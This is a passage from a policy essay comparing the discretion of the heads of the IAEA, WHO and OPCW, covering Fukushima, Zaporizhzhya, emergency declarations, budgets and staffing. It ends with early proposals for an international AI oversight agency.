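States have kept it this way because they regard reactor safety as a national responsibility. A government that licenses a plant is answerable to the people living near it and does not want foreign officials to overrule its engineers. Iran told the Board in September 2026 that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests exclusively with each State" (Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). The United States defended much the same position in 2011.

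### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, could not order Japan to do anything. Two 1986 conventions, negotiated after the Chernobyl accident, require states to notify others of a dangerous release and allow states to request help. Neither allows the agency to take charge of an accident or enter a country without its consent. Amano instead offered experts, passed on what Japan told him and travelled to Tokyo to ask for more information.

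The Director General had more freedom once the worst of the emergency was over. According to the IAEA's *Developing Action Plan*, he sent an international fact-finding mission to the site and called a conference of ministers in Vienna for June. The ministers asked him to draft an action plan for the Board and the General Conference, so his mandate came from a meeting he had called himself.

Amano wanted more peer reviews, in which a team of foreign experts checks whether a plant or regulator meets the agency's standards. His proposals included making the reviews mandatory and covering 10 percent of the world's reactors within three years, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. With about 440 reactors in operation, that was roughly 15 a year. The agency had also suggested that it could choose the reactors at random.

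The Secretariat's successive drafts dropped most of these ideas before the governors met in September. According to Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, the numerical target and the random selection went first, and a later version added the word "voluntarily" to the passage on reviews. Diplomats mainly blamed American pressure.

The board adopted the eight-page plan by consensus, but Dahl, reporting for Reuters, described a debate between states that wanted stronger international commitments and others that wanted safety to stay under national control. Switzerland called the plan "a considerable step backwards" from what many states had asked for in June. Canada predicted that people would see it as "a timid response by the Agency" and said it fell short of Amano's own recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011). Amano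 called it "a significant step forward", according to the IAEA's *September Board of Governors' Meeting Concludes* (2011).

A stronger draft would probably not have produced mandatory reviews. Its supporters might have outvoted the United States on the Board, but the Statute lets the agency apply its standards to a state's own reactors only at that state's request. The vote would therefore not have given reviewers access to American plants. Amano could choose between a weak plan that everyone accepted and a strong one that the countries with the most reactors could ignore. He can fairly be criticised for giving way before the governors had to state their positions in a vote.

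The plan did ask each country with nuclear power plants to voluntarily host at least one review of a plant's operation within three years, starting with older plants. The agency revised its standards to take account of the accident, and the Board approved revised requirements for reactor design at the same September meeting.

The plan also enlarged the Secretariat's role in future accidents. During Fukushima, critics had complained that the agency did little more than repeat Japanese announcements. The governors now asked the Secretariat to analyse the available information and publish its own view of how an emergency might develop. This gave future Directors General authority to contradict a government that played down an accident, which may matter more than the missing target for reviews. The agency's emergency centre in Vienna has since run around the clock during the wars in Iran and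 the Gulf, tracking radiation levels at the sites under attack.

### Zaporizhzhya

On 4 March 2022 Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Nobody had written safety standards for a plant on a front line with an occupying army inside it. Grossi had offered the Board a substitute two days earlier, when he listed "seven indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety in war:

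1. Nobody damages the reactors, fuel stores or other structures.
2. All safety and security systems work at all times.
3. The staff can do their jobs and take decisions without undue pressure.
4. Every site has a secure electricity supply from outside.
5. Supplies and transport reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency services function.
7. The plant can communicate reliably with its regulator.

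Grossi had taken all the requirements from existing standards and shortened them into a list that a general or a journalist could follow. He did not ask the governors to approve it. The next day the Board adopted its own resolution by 26 votes to two, with Russia and China against. The resolution deplored Russia's invasion and called on Russia to stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites.

Grossi led a team across the front line to the plant at the start of September 2022. Some of its members stayed, and agency experts have worked there in rotation ever since. The mission needed Ukraine's request, because the plant is legally Ukrainian, and Russia's consent, because Russian soldiers control the gates, but it did not need a Board vote. Two weeks later the Board again called on Russia to end its actions at the plant.

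In May 2023 Grossi presented five further principles to the UN Security Council, for the Zaporizhzhya plant alone. Under these principles, nobody should attack the plant, launch attacks from it, or use it to store heavy weapons or house troops who could attack from it. Both sides should keep its outside power supply safe, protect its essential systems from attack and sabotage, and do nothing to undermine the other principles. Although the Council did not vote on them, Grossi has treated them as a standard, and his staff at the plant report on whether the two armies observe them.

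The fourth pillar has caused the most trouble. The six reactors have been shut down for years, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. When the outside lines fail, the plant has to use diesel generators. On 8 November 2026 it lost all outside power for about ten hours, the 27th such loss since the invasion, after the only working line, the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1, disconnected. Energoatom, the Ukrainian operator, counted it as the 16th outage of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026), though the operator and the agency count events differently.

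A longer outage, the 28th by the agency's count, began on 25 November. Four of the plant's 19 diesel generators started automatically, and staff then shut down two of them and turned off the heating to save fuel, although the temperature had fallen to zero, according to Report.az's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). The plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. On 1 December it told the agency that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March.

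Since October 2025 the agency has negotiated local ceasefires with both armies, because repair crews cannot work on a power line under fire. The ninth took effect on 5 December 2026. Xinhua headlined its report *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), but the agency had only reported that repairs could begin on the north side of the Dnipro river. Grossi is also trying to arrange diesel deliveries that his experts would escort, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*. The experts would watch the transfer into storage and check how the plant used the fuel, presumably to reassure Ukraine that it was not going to Russian vehicles.

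| Step | Who started it | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pillars, March 2022 | Grossi | Did not vote on the list, but later referred to it |
| Calls on Russia to stop its actions at nuclear sites, 2022 | The Board | Adopted resolutions in March, September and November |
| Mission at the plant, since September 2022 | Grossi, with the consent of both sides | Did not need to authorise it |
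| Five principles, May 2023 | Grossi, at the Security Council | Did not vote |
| Local ceasefires, since October 2025 | Grossi and his staff | Did not vote |
| Missions to Ukrainian substations | The Secretariat, with Ukraine | Backed such missions in a resolution of March 2026 |

In March 2026 the Board passed a resolution by 20 votes to four, with ten abstentions, according to Energoatom's *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution* (2026). The resolution concerned attacks on the electricity grid that supplies Ukraine's nuclear plants and stressed the importance of the agency's missions to assess the damage. By November the agency had inspected 19 substations, according to Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026).

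Grossi therefore took most of the practical steps himself. The Statute does not mention ceasefires, and a strict reader could question whether a "chief administrative officer" should mediate between two armies. Grossi could answer that the Board has authority over him and has not told him to stop in more than four years. The governors also had little reason to take over, because Russia would not accept a ceasefire from a body that had voted to condemn it but could accept one from an official who had not voted.

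### Should he name the attacker?

Both sides want more from Grossi than that. Russia says that Ukraine is shelling the plant, and Ukraine denies it. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in May 2026 that he wanted the agency's leaders only to call things by their proper names, not to make a legal finding, according to Mail.ru. Alexei Likhachev of Rosatom also wanted the agency to condemn a September attack on diesel trucks near the plant. Ulyanov repeated the demand at the Board in November, when the plant's management put the number of employees killed since April at 15, according to Life.ru.

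Grossi says that Ukraine and Western governments also press him to name the attacker. According to Lenta.ru, he told a Russian news agency in July that he understood why people expected him to pick up a microphone and declare country A guilty and country B innocent. He has refused, saying that the agency has neither the mandate to identify attackers nor the means, since it would have to follow all military operations in the region. He has also said, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that inspectors often cannot reach the site of a strike straight away, and that after 24 to 30 hours somebody may have moved or altered the debris. In November he added that his staff were observers, not political analysts, and had to be able to check for themselves anything they said.

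The argument about evidence is strong, and Russia has strengthened it. In May 2026 the plant's management reported that a drone had blown a hole in the wall of a turbine hall. Agency experts who live on the site asked to see the damage and were still waiting for permission when the agency published its statement, according to Censor.NET's *Grossi demands that IAEA mission be allowed into ZNPP facility* (2026). A government that controls the evidence cannot reasonably demand a verdict from experts whose access to it has been delayed by that same government.

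The best argument for naming attackers is that not naming them does harm. When Grossi calls for restraint "from both sides", he asks as much of a party that may have done nothing as of the one that fired. The attacker faces no consequences, and after 28 power losses it is hard to argue that general appeals work. An inspector who has examined a drone fragment may also know more about its origin than any foreign ministry will admit.

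A mistaken accusation would do serious harm. If Grossi blamed Ukraine, it could withdraw its consent to the mission. If he blamed Russia, his staff could lose access to the plant, and he would have nobody to call when the next power line failed. Identifying an attacker also takes specialists. The OPCW needed a dedicated team to do it in Syria, whereas Grossi has a few safety engineers at the plant.

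Grossi sometimes goes further without naming anyone. After a fire at one of the plant's cooling towers, his experts reported that it had not started at the base, which ruled out some explanations. In November 2023 agency staff heard rockets, and Grossi expressed special concern about "the apparent firing of rockets from near the plant", according to Fenbert (2023), in *IAEA*. Anyone who knew which army held the area could infer who had fired them. Regularly publishing such details, including every refusal of access, would help governments judge the attacks without requiring inspectors to make claims they could not defend.

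Iran's complaint that Grossi condemns attacks on nuclear sites selectively is harder to answer. After drones killed workers at Zaporizhzhya in the autumn of 2026, Grossi said on 9 November that he "strongly condemns the deadly strikes", without naming an attacker, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Drone strike kills worker at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant, IAEA says*. Iran's mission in Vienna, which had already accused him of bias in his safeguards reports, asked why he had not used the same words when American and Israeli forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites. It called "selective outrage" "a pillar of a résumé", referring to his campaign to lead the United Nations, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran criticizes Grossi's double standard over condemnation of attacks on nuclear facilities*.

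In June, after a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, Grossi told the Board that attacks on nuclear facilities were unacceptable and that the agency had no "double or triple standards" (IAEA 2026). He named no attacker there either, which is consistent with his record, but he is less consistent about condemning attacks. His argument about evidence does not explain this inconsistency, because the United States and Israel announced their strikes on Iran themselves. He can condemn an attack at Zaporizhzhya without offending anyone in particular, since both sides deny responsibility. If he condemned the strikes on Iran in the same words, everyone would know he meant the United States and Israel.

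The members have condemned an attacker by name before. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, the Board strongly condemned the attack within days and recommended suspending Israel's membership, according to *Iran Statement at the Special Session of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna. The General Conference suspended assistance to Israel but not its membership. After the strikes of June 2025, the Board held two special meetings and condemned nobody. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, blamed American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A Director General who then condemned the United States would be taking a position that the Board had declined to take.

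Grossi could still quote a position that the General Conference has taken. It has declared that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute, and Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna cited this text in March 2026. If Grossi repeated that sentence after every attack, in Ukraine, Iran or the Emirates, he would be using the members' words, not his own. Washington, which has opposed some of the resolutions in this series, would object, but it would have to direct its objection at the Conference. But the sentence is a legal judgment, and he has generally left those to governments.

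### How the WHO declares an emergency

The WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern," a power that the IAEA's Director General lacks. The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The WHO's Constitution assigns emergency measures to its Board, but governments gave the Director-General the power to make this declaration in a separate treaty, the International Health Regulations.

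The power grew out of an official acting without it. During the outbreak of the lung disease SARS in 2003, Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Toronto and other places, although no rule gave her the authority to do so. Canada protested. When governments rewrote the Regulations two years later, they could have forbidden such advice. Instead they gave the Director-General the power to issue it and laid down a procedure:

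1. A government that identifies an event that may be an international emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them.
2. If the Director-General thinks that the event is an emergency, he consults the government concerned. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the procedure continues without its agreement.
3. He convenes an Emergency Committee and chooses its members from a roster of experts. At least one should be an expert whom the affected state has nominated. That state can present its case to the committee.
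4. The committee gives its advice, and the Director-General decides. He must consider the advice, the state's information, the scientific evidence and the risks to health, of international spread and to traffic.
5. If he declares an emergency, he issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless he extends them.

The Board does not vote at any point. But governments do not have to follow the recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice. A declaration mainly alerts health ministries, attracts money and puts pressure on countries to report their cases.

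### COVID-19 and mpox

On 22 January 2020 the Emergency Committee met to discuss a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Its members were about evenly divided on whether to recommend declaring an emergency, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, asked them to continue the next day. Several still thought a declaration was too early, partly because the Regulations offered only a choice between an emergency and no emergency. Fewer than 600 people were known to be infected, nearly all in China. Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway, but he did not.

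Tedros then flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping. On 30 January the committee met again, and almost all its members favoured a declaration, which Tedros made that evening. By then China had reported more than 7,000 cases, and other countries fewer than 100.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up at the request of the member states, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. That was a significant delay in an epidemic that was doubling within about a week. But the panel called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier announcement might have changed little in countries that ignored the later one.

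Tedros acted differently on mpox, a viral disease that had long circulated in parts of Africa and began to spread widely in Europe and the Americas in the spring of 2022. In June the committee advised against a declaration, reportedly by 11 members to three, and he accepted the advice. It met again on 21 July, when there were about 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement.

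The opponents pointed out that few patients became seriously ill and that cases were concentrated among men who had sex with men. They feared that a declaration would stigmatise these men while doing little to help them. Supporters replied that the virus was spreading in ways nobody fully understood and that the WHO should use every tool it had. Tedros agreed with the six supporters. He said publicly that the committee had not reached consensus, and the WHO published both sides' arguments.

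Cases soon fell in the worst-affected countries, and the Director-General ended the emergency in May 2023. The fall in cases does not settle whether he or the committee's majority was right, because vaccination, changes in behaviour and immunity all contributed, and the declaration may have hastened the first two. The case does show the purpose of leaving the decision to him, since the WHO would have declared no emergency in July 2022 if the majority had decided.

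By then, Tedros also no longer needed the member states' votes. They had given him a second term two months earlier, and the WHO allows its Director-General only one renewal. In January 2020 he still had to win re-election. Two decisions are far too few to prove that this influenced him, but they fit what supporters of term limits would predict.

### The amended Regulations and their critics

The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The main change added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease meets the existing test and four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely in several states or be at high risk of doing so; it must exceed or threaten to exceed the capacity of their health systems; it must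 cause or threaten substantial social or economic disruption; and it must require rapid international action by whole governments.

The Director-General makes this decision too, because the procedure is the same. Negotiators also discussed a lower level of alert for outbreaks that were worrying but not yet emergencies, which would have suited the divided committee of January 2020, but they left it out. They also dropped an early proposal to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations.

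The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened national sovereignty. The objection is legally weak, because no government has to close a school or buy a vaccine on the Director-General's instructions. It has more force in practice, because his decision to declare an emergency can lead to large losses for the affected state, which has no right of appeal. Other countries may close their borders to its travellers whatever he recommends, as many did to China in 2020. Declarations may also have larger effects in future, since the Pandemic Agreement that the Assembly adopted in 2025 links the supply of vaccines and medicines to a declared pandemic emergency.

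Other critics worry more about the advice the Director-General receives, because he chooses the committee that is supposed to check his judgment. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the WHO kept the members' names secret to protect them from lobbying, and journalists later found that some experts who advised it had received money from drug companies. A review of the WHO's response found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. The WHO now publishes the names.

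Governments could instead give the decision to declare an emergency to the WHO's Board. But one of the Board's members may come from the country with the outbreak, which would have a strong reason to ask for more time. Its allies might support it, and smaller states that depend on its trade might abstain. The known failures of the present system are mostly delays, as in January 2020 and in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when the WHO waited until more than 900 people had died, and a vote among governments would probably cause more of them.

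A declaration would be easier to control after the Director-General has made it. For instance, the Board could be required to confirm an emergency within a month or let it lapse, which would still allow him to act at once. In 2022 the Board set up a standing committee on health emergencies, which reviews the information behind a declaration and can give advice but cannot cancel the declaration. A state that wants an emergency on its territory to end can put its case to the Emergency Committee, and the Director-General then decides.

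## Budget, staff and information

Grossi could negotiate ceasefires around the Zaporizhzhya plant without a Board vote, but he needs the Board's money to pay the people he sends there. The everyday controls on a director-general are the budget, the staff regulations and the duty to report. Each has gaps, which sometimes benefit a donor or a large contributor more than the director-general.

### From draft to budget

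The IAEA plans its work two years at a time. Under *The Financial Regulations of the Agency* (2016), the Director General drafts the programme and budget and sends the draft to the Board at least 45 days before the governors consider it. The governors may change it as they see fit before submitting it to the Conference, which can send it back but cannot rewrite it. Both bodies need a two-thirds majority to approve a budget, so twelve governors can block one, just as they can block a candidate for Director General.

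Writing the first draft of the budget gives the Director General an advantage, because the Board's 35 governments find it easier to trim a plan than to write one. He also estimates what other people's proposals would cost. The IAEA's *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Board of Governors* (1957), the Board's original rules, barred governors from voting on a proposal that would cost money until he had reported on its financial effects. But the Conference approves the budget section by section, and he needs the Board's prior approval to move money between sections, for example from cancer care to inspections.

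The regular budget, which members finance almost entirely through compulsory dues, is €442.1 million for 2026, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Verification, mostly safeguards, takes 39 percent of the operating part. The document also lists work that the agency plans to do only if donors pay for it. The table gives operating costs for 2026 in millions of euros.

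| Programme | Regular budget | Work that needs donors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | 171.4 | 40.2 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 8.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environmental protection | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 22.9 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 3.0 |

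Five of the six programmes received the same sum as in 2025, to the euro. Administration gained €279,168, which came out of the capital budget. Governments disagree about how to divide the money, so the old division is the easiest to agree on. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that negotiates together with China, wants the budget to treat safety, safeguards and the promotion of nuclear technology as equally important. The EU (2026) expects safeguards to need more money, because the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing. Either side could probably find the twelve governors needed to block the other's proposal.

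The total has barely changed either. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, an opinion article in The Korea Times (2026), attributes this to the Geneva Group, in which the main Western contributors coordinate their policy on UN budgets. In the 1980s the group began to impose "zero real growth", which lets a budget rise only with prices. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget the same in cash, so inflation reduces its value.

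For 2026 and 2027 Grossi proposed zero real growth, with an increase of 3.8 percent a year to cover rising prices. The member states agreed on zero nominal growth instead. Because the 2027 budget builds on the lower 2026 figure, the two-year total is €51.0 million less than he proposed. The EU called zero nominal growth unsustainable over time but accepted this budget "in the spirit of consensus".

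Trevor Findlay's review of the whole agency for a Canadian think tank, *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (2012), credited zero real growth with keeping it compact and forcing it to keep looking for savings. Findlay still thought governments should pay more, and he was writing about a budget that at least kept pace with prices.

### When the largest payer is late

The IAEA bases members' dues on the UN's scale and gives some states partial relief on the cost of safeguards, according to its proposed scale for 2026. The United States, the largest payer, contributes about a quarter. It and China together account for 45 percent, or nearly €200 million, and The Korea Times reported that both have increasingly failed to pay on time.

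Members' dues are payable at the start of the year, or 30 days after the Director General's notice if that is later. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the total of its dues for the preceding two years. A government can therefore pay more than a year late and still vote on the budget in the meantime.

Grossi reported a serious cash shortage in November 2025, when the EU (2025) noted that all its members had paid in full. In June 2026 he told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August (EU, 2026). It was still operating in the autumn, so some money must have arrived. He cannot borrow to fill the gap, because the Statute gives only the Board that power. The Secretariat has proposed enlarging the reserve that covers late payments to a twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. That would pay for one month, which would not cover the shortfall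 if nearly €200 million is late.

The OPCW's position is worse. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to a Reuters report that Al-Monitor published. By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for the year, the weapons expert Greg Koblentz said, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The organisation had already used up its €8 million reserve. Dallafior, its Director-General, told her staff only that the "largest payer" had not paid in full. She did not name the United States, just as Grossi did not name those responsible when he spoke about attacks.

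Withholding money is easier than winning a vote. The United States needs eleven allies on the IAEA's Board to defeat a budget, but it can leave the agency short of cash on its own. However, the missing money does not come out of the programme that the payer dislikes. Dallafior, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, listed deployments to Syria among the work she would pause, although the United States bombed Syrian sites in 2018 over chemical weapons that her inspectors are now trying to destroy. Withholding money also gives discretion to the director-general, who usually decides what to postpone and may choose work that the payer wants done.

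Grossi has been careful about American arrears. In August 2026, while campaigning to become UN Secretary-General, he told an audience in Washington that he did not find the American decision to withhold or delay UN dues "illogical", according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He added that dues are an obligation. He needed American support for his candidacy, but any head of the IAEA would have reason to be polite to the government that pays a quarter of the agency's budget.

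### Money with conditions

The Director General can also raise money outside the regular budget. The IAEA's financial regulations allow governments, international organisations and private donors to offer it. He may accept money that comes with conditions if "in his opinion" it fits a project that the agency's governing bodies have already authorised and creates no costs that the agency cannot cover. The conditions must be consistent with the Statute and must not hamper the project. He reports such gifts to the Board periodically, after accepting them. The Board decides only on offers that he does not accept himself.

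Voluntary contributions made up 34.7 percent of the agency's €708.2 million revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77. Not all of this money is earmarked. Part of it probably goes to the Technical Cooperation Fund, which supports projects mainly in developing countries. The Conference sets an annual target for the fund.

Earmarked money matters most in nuclear security, which protects nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The regular budget provides €7.3 million for it in 2026, and the agency hopes to raise another €43.0 million from donors. About 85 percent of the planned work therefore depends on governments that can each decide whether to pay, and for what. The EU complains about this dependence, but as long as the total regular budget stays frozen, moving the work into it would mean cutting something else.

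Donors cannot give the agency a new task, because their money has to fit authorised work. But the member states accept a programme much larger than the dues can finance, and the donors choose which of the unfunded parts go ahead. This strengthens both the donors and the Director General, who can look for sponsors for projects he favours without winning the votes of two thirds of the Board. Governors whose countries have no money to give lose the most influence.

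The Group of 77 warns that relying too much on voluntary money could harm the agency's independence. In safeguards, the worry is that donors may appear to have influence. Almost a fifth of the planned operating work on verification depends on donors, and a government under inspection can always ask who paid. Paying for cameras does not let a donor decide the agency's conclusions, but the agency could explain this more easily if the money came from all members' dues.

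### Who gets the jobs

Salaries and benefits take €324.1 million, or 74 percent, of the operating budget. Grossi has capped that share at 75 percent, so he has little room for new posts while the budget is not growing.

Under the IAEA's Statute, geographical spread and the size of members' contributions rank below competence as hiring criteria, and the two favour different candidates. In May 2026 the Group of 77 asked the Director General to hire more people from developing countries with few or no nationals in the Secretariat, particularly at "senior and policy-making levels". He has no binding quotas, but the governments that make such requests also vote on his reappointment. The IAEA normally limits professional staff to about seven years, which opens posts to more nationalities but also means that inspectors leave when they know the countries they inspect well.

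Governments care most about the deputies who head the six departments. No rule reserves these posts for any nationality, but from the 1990s into the 2020s an American headed the management department and a Russian headed the nuclear energy department. A Director General could legally break with such a custom, but he would still need the offended government's vote and dues. At the OPCW, Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy finally exhausted the US government's patience with him. Tariq Rauf suspects that candidates for Director General promise senior jobs, which is plausible partly because candidates have little else to offer.

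Some governments also lend the agency specialists, whom it calls cost-free experts, and go on paying their salaries. The IAEA's rules on gifts of services apply much the same tests as those on gifts of money, and the Director General may delegate the decision to accept such gifts to his deputies. A deputy whom a government regards as its own could therefore, in principle, accept that government's experts.

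A frozen budget makes such an offer hard to refuse, especially for rare skills such as analysing satellite images or weapons designs. The ban on outside instructions covers the Secretariat's work, but an expert whose salary and next job both depend on a ministry at home will know what the ministry wants to hear without being told. Only fairly rich countries can afford to lend people, so the practice also reduces the geographical spread that the Group of 77 wants. The agency would reduce the risk of bias if it published how many such experts each government pays for and kept them away from assessments of that government's rivals.

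### What the governors get to see

The IAEA Board's first rules, written in 1957, required the Director General to report at least every two months on all major developments. He also had to urgently inform the Board of "any fact which may require its intervention", and the rule left him to judge which facts those were. He could ask for a Board meeting, and at the time the agency expected the Board to be ready to meet at short notice. He could attend every meeting and, with the chair's approval, speak at any time, but he could not vote. Meetings were private unless the governors decided otherwise.

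The Director General's reports on individual countries usually go to governments as restricted documents, which they are not supposed to publish until the Board releases them, but the reports on Iran tend to reach journalists within hours. Albright and his colleagues published their analysis of the May 2025 assessment six days before the Board voted on it. A government that leaks a report can choose which passage reporters see first, and the Director General cannot easily correct the impression it gives without discussing a confidential text. He therefore has to write each sentence knowing that it may be quoted alone.

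The governors can question the staff as well as read the reports. Before the Board's debate on Iran in June 2026, for example, Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, gave a technical briefing, for which the EU (2026) thanked him. But the governors do not see everything he sees, because the model safeguards agreement lets the agency give the Board specific information about a state only to the extent needed to fulfil the agency's responsibilities. This restriction makes sense because some governors represent the inspected state's enemies or commercial rivals.

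The reports draw on a record that no government could assemble for itself. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Governments can freeze the Director General's budget or refuse him another term, but they depend on him to find out whether a seal in an enrichment plant is intact.

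Reporting to the board is the main source of influence for Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and it depends on access. Since June 2025 he has had nothing new to report on most of Iran's facilities beyond his lack of access to them. Governments can also challenge a report's legal standing without disputing its facts. Russia, Iran and China did so in June 2026, when they called Grossi's report on Iran legally invalid, according to Ulyanov's (2026) *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*.

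### Intelligence from governments

A few governments have information that the inspectors lack. Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, each member "should" give the agency information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", so governments decide what to hand over and when. The Board left intelligence out of its 1992 decision on special inspections, so the Director General and his staff have had to check that intelligence themselves.

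The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a document by comparing it with material it can verify itself. In 2003 the United States gave the agency papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. That March, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

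No single comparison can prove that a document is genuine, although one can expose a forgery. In November 2011 Amano reported on possible weapons work in Iran, using material from more than ten member states as well as the agency's own findings. He judged the information "overall, credible" because the different parts agreed with one another. Agreement is a reasonable test if the sources are independent, but a reader of the report could not tell whether some of the governments had drawn on the same source. Iran said that the documents were fabricated. In earlier years it had complained, with some justification, that the agency wanted it to respond to documents without giving it copies, which the governments that supplied them had not allowed.

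The Director General is safest when his inspectors use intelligence only to decide where to look. In North Korea, Blix could defend his request with the agency's own samples, without the American satellite images. When intelligence is the main evidence, he has to vouch for a source that neither the Board nor the accused state can examine.

### Measuring independence

In 2016 the political scientists Michael Bauer and Jörn Ege proposed an index of secretariats' independence. It separates "autonomy of will", a secretariat's capacity to form its own preferences, from "autonomy of action", its capacity to pursue them. The index is based mainly on formal features. Those used to assess autonomy of will include the cohesion of the staff and the secretariat's capacity for research. Those used to assess autonomy of action include its powers over the agenda, its power to penalise members, and its own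 money and personnel.

By these criteria the IAEA is strong in some respects and weak in others. Its Director General prepares the Board's provisional agenda and commands a large expert staff, but most of those experts leave after a few years, and he cannot penalise anyone. The agency itself raises €6.7 million of its regular budget of about €445.7 million, from interest, laboratory services and similar sources. The OPCW's secretariat seems formally at least as strong, because the Chemical Weapons Convention assigns verification to it directly. But the OPCW's members dismissed Bustani in the middle of his term, which no IAEA Board has done to a Director General.

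An index of formal rules cannot explain why directors-general with the same powers use them differently. Blix invoked Article 73 in North Korea, while ElBaradei and Amano did not invoke it in Syria. Financial independence is also hard to score, because voluntary contributions make the Director General less dependent on the Board but more dependent on donors, and a single number can reflect only one of these effects. The scores are more useful for comparing many organisations, where interviewing diplomats from each is not feasible.

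Findlay spent two and a half years studying documents and interviewing and consulting officials and diplomats. He concluded that the IAEA was irreplaceable, cheap for what it does and "effective and efficient — mostly". He found that sharper divisions between developed and developing countries had eroded the habit of consensus in its governing bodies. He also wrote that the agency had not used all the authority it had, and had sometimes missed opportunities "staring it in the face". An index that counts powers would therefore include some that the agency does not use.

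His method has its own weaknesses. He does not name the officials he interviewed, so readers cannot weigh what each of them said, and a former deputy director general reviewed his draft chapters on management and finance. The book also appeared ten years before Grossi crossed the front line to Zaporizhzhya, a good example of a Director General taking an opportunity. But the complaint about unused authority still holds for special inspections.

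## The director and the council in proposed AI agencies

The founders of a new agency could settle in advance who may start an inspection, how a director-general can lose the job and how long an emergency rule lasts, points on which older agencies often had to improvise. Governments have not yet settled these points for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, scholars and heads of government have called for an international body, but as of early December 2026 no worldwide agency has inspectors who can enter an AI laboratory or data centre. Most proposals describe only the tasks such an agency would perform. One draft treaty also sets voting rules for a council and gives its director-general an emergency power.

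### Calls for an agency

OpenAI has suggested an international AI agency several times. On 13 May 2026 its vice-president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters at a briefing that the United States could lead a global body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He said the body could resemble the IAEA, and that one way to build it was to connect the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. He did not describe a board or a director.

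The company's chief executive and chief scientist went further in June, calling for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They did not suggest who in the organisation would decide when work on the most advanced models needed to slow.

Sam Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that by September OpenAI was proposing common methods for measuring what models can do and for reporting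 incidents, and that OpenAI said these standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release. A body that only agrees on standards can manage with a small staff and a director who edits drafts, but one that can slow down a company needs inspectors and a way to decide when the company disagrees with them.

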